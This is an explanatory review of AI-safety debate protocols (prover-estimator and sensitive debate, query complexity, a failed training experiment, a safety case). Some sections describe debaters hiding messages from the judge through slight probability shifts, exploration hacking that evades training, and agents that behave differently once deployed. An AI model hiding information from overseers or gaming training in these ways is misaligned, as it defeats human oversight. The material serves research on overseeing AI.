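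Alice must also write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check it, given enough time. A programmer would have to explain why every piece of a large program works, while the halving game required details only about the disputed part. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring this full explanation. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that those judgments are right.

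### How little the judge has to read

The debaters have to write a great deal, but the judge can skip nearly all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read by **debate query complexity**, the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict.

Suppose the answer depends on a computation with s elementary operations, each of which takes two bits and produces one. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location Bob gives, which takes log₂ s bits. It then reads three more bits, the operation's result and its two inputs. The total is

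log₂ s + 3

This comes to 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion. The debaters can also use this method on the judge's own work. Alice can write out the calculation the judge would have used to check a debate, and Bob can point to an error in it. The judge can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log₂ n, where n is the length of the question.

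The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. If the judge chooses at random what to read and may be wrong up to a third of the time, this minimum falls by at most three bits.

These numbers don't measure the effort a human judge would need. The theorem's judge checks an operation whose rule it knows exactly, while a person might have to interpret a sentence or assess a scientific method. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens with realistic debaters, or with a judge whose workings the debaters can't inspect, such as a language model. If the theorem is a guide, the judge's reading time is a smaller obstacle than the honest debater's ability to find the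 flaw.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep the shortcut of the halving game without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
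2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A random draw from those probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule works out whether the main claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
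5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2.
6. In the last round, the judge rules on one small claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the ruling, and in which direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The middle rounds test whether his probabilities are consistent with one another, and the last round tests them against the judge.

An obfuscated argument might have ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold. One is false, but nobody knows which. Bob can say, without contradicting himself, that the main claim is certainly false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, because each is equally likely to be the false one. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She also averages zero if she says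 that 90% is too high. In a debate where Bob had to pick the false subclaim, Alice would win nine times in ten.

But a dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities when all ten subclaims are true. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but wrong by only 0.1 about each subclaim, so Alice gains little by exposing him. The protocol therefore multiplies the rewards by a fixed number, ρ, in each successive round, so that Bob loses more when the judge exposes him than he gained earlier.

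The required ρ depends on how sensitive the argument is to small errors. A step is **ρ-stable** if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The example with ten necessary subclaims has ρ = 10. An argument that draws on many independent sources can have a much lower ρ, because several sources would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion.

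Alice can count on winning with a true answer only if she can find a stable way to break it down and knows whether each subclaim is true. The protocol resists lies even without stability. If a correct argument isn't stable enough, Alice may lose with it, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't reward her for being wrong. Mathematical proofs are an obvious problem because one bad step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the mathematical parts and leaving the less exact claims to debate. An earlier version of their paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

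The corrected theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate d levels deep. If Alice is right only a fraction c of the time and Bob plays well, she gets at most about c/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and three levels, the guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/256, while a single ruling by the judge can be worth almost a full point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training would need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal.

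The theorem also doesn't provide a way to train a good Bob. It proves that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth on average. But the proof constructs this Bob with a procedure nobody could run, because it requires looking up the true answers. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

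Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so it has to adapt as hers changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### An optimal protocol for sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, without estimating whether any of them is true.

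1. Alice divides the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates ρ, the sensitivity of her argument to errors. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each subclaim matters to the conclusion.
4. Alice divides that subclaim in turn. After d levels the judge rules on the one that remains, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

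Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a certain method. If she says that 66 do when at most 49 do, at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding an error, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says that only 50 do, a single error is enough to overturn her conclusion, and ρ rises to 50.

| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Minimum chance of exposing a lie, one level | Minimum chance, three similar levels |
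|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 1.7% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 | 50 | 2% | 0.0008% |
| All 99 steps must be right | 1 | 99 | 1% | 0.0001% |

In general, one debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, so a single loss is enough to expose a lying Alice. In the first row, 174 three-level debates would expose a lie with 95% probability. They would need 174 human judgments, whereas checking every bottom-level subclaim would need 970,299.

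Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgment as a black box. In the first row, any such protocol needs at least 53 judgments to be right 95% of the time. They call their protocol instance-optimal because this limit applies to each argument, not just the hardest ones.

This limit also explains why obfuscated arguments have been so hard to handle. If all N steps of an argument must be right, then ρ = N, and the 1/N chance of finding the flaw at random is close to the best that any protocol of this kind can achieve. The practical remedy is to reject such arguments and require Alice to find one that is less sensitive to errors, which may not exist.

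The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate in two respects. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't need to adapt to Alice. The guarantee also holds on every question, not just on average. But the training signal is still weak. In the first row of the table, a liar in a three-level debate might lose only 1.7% of the time.

Some of these problems may not need a second debater. In standard interactive proofs, a single prover can convince a judge of any claim in PSPACE, but this fails in general when the computation depends on black-box human judgments. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one prover is enough if the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the judgments, or if the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of low sensitivity. The method requires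 everyone to agree on the whole computation in advance, whereas in debate Alice can choose her subclaims as she goes.

### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. Both roles started from the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash ruled on the claims at the end of each debate. The estimator learned from those rulings after every batch of debates, while the prover updated its strategy only after every fifth batch.

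Neither model improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover had barely changed from the original model by the end of training. Larger versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In one debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

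Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable with ordinary reinforcement learning, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because the prover barely changed and the experiment therefore can't show what behavior those incentives would have produced. The subclaims were also incoherent, which violated the theorem's assumptions from the start. Much larger models have learned from simpler proposer-critic debates, so model size may matter more than Guan and Hou suggest.

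They also used short debates with no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so they did not test the protocol on the problem it was designed to solve. They propose training the estimator by itself first, making sure the final rulings are consistent, and adding arguments with hidden flaws only once training is stable. Even then, the weak signal the theorem predicts could slow learning.

### What debaters reveal while winning honestly

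A debater that always wins with the right answer may still have other aims. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater that argues truthfully that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence suggesting that the owner neglected its maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe that the owner was negligent, a claim the debate never tested.

Their mathematical model, in which a debater hides a message by shifting its probabilities slightly up or down, uses the version of doubly-efficient debate with varying human judgments. That protocol has to tolerate small errors because even an honest debater can only estimate the probabilities. With K = 1, Alice can shift every probability by up to 1/2,400 while her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the procedure would give by itself. The information she passes on in each round depends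 on the square of the shift, so with shifts that small she would need millions of rounds to reveal most of a single yes-or-no fact.

The channel is therefore slow in this model. Debaters who use ordinary language have more freedom because they can choose which true statements to make and how to phrase them, and nobody has a comparable bound for that case.

Holland and colleagues' remedy lets Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. Making the window four times longer halves the smallest steady lean he can detect. When the answer is yes, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose lean is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The guarantee covers only this way of hiding information, so a debater that varied the direction of its lean might get around it.

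### What a safety case would still need

The proofs cover only part of the argument that Buhl and colleagues outline for the safety of an AI research agent. Their argument makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best play.
2. At their best play, the debaters give correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The agent stays about as accurate after deployment.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

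The first claim fails if a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. No reliable check for it exists yet, but one possible check is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If Alice's reward then falls sharply, the debaters have probably not reached their best play.

The theorems only partly support the second claim. They are meant to show that a short debate gives the same result as an exhaustive one, in which the judge considers every possible argument and reply. The exhaustive debate must also lead to the truth, which requires human judgments without serious systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. They give no evidence that real research questions have stable arguments, because they don't yet know how to show it.

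Ambiguous terms could also cause trouble, since prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination. If a word changes meaning between subclaims, a judge who sees only the last subclaim won't notice. Intuitive knowledge is another problem, because a model may be unable to break it into subclaims.

For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues rely on continued debate training while the agent is in use. The fourth claim depends on where the agent works. In their example, it runs for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research report, after which the developers reset the data centre. They argue that even if every remaining error were as harmful as possible, the agent would have too few opportunities to cause a disaster. If one wrong action could be catastrophic, retraining would come too late, so the developer would also need evidence that the agent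 doesn't behave differently once deployed.
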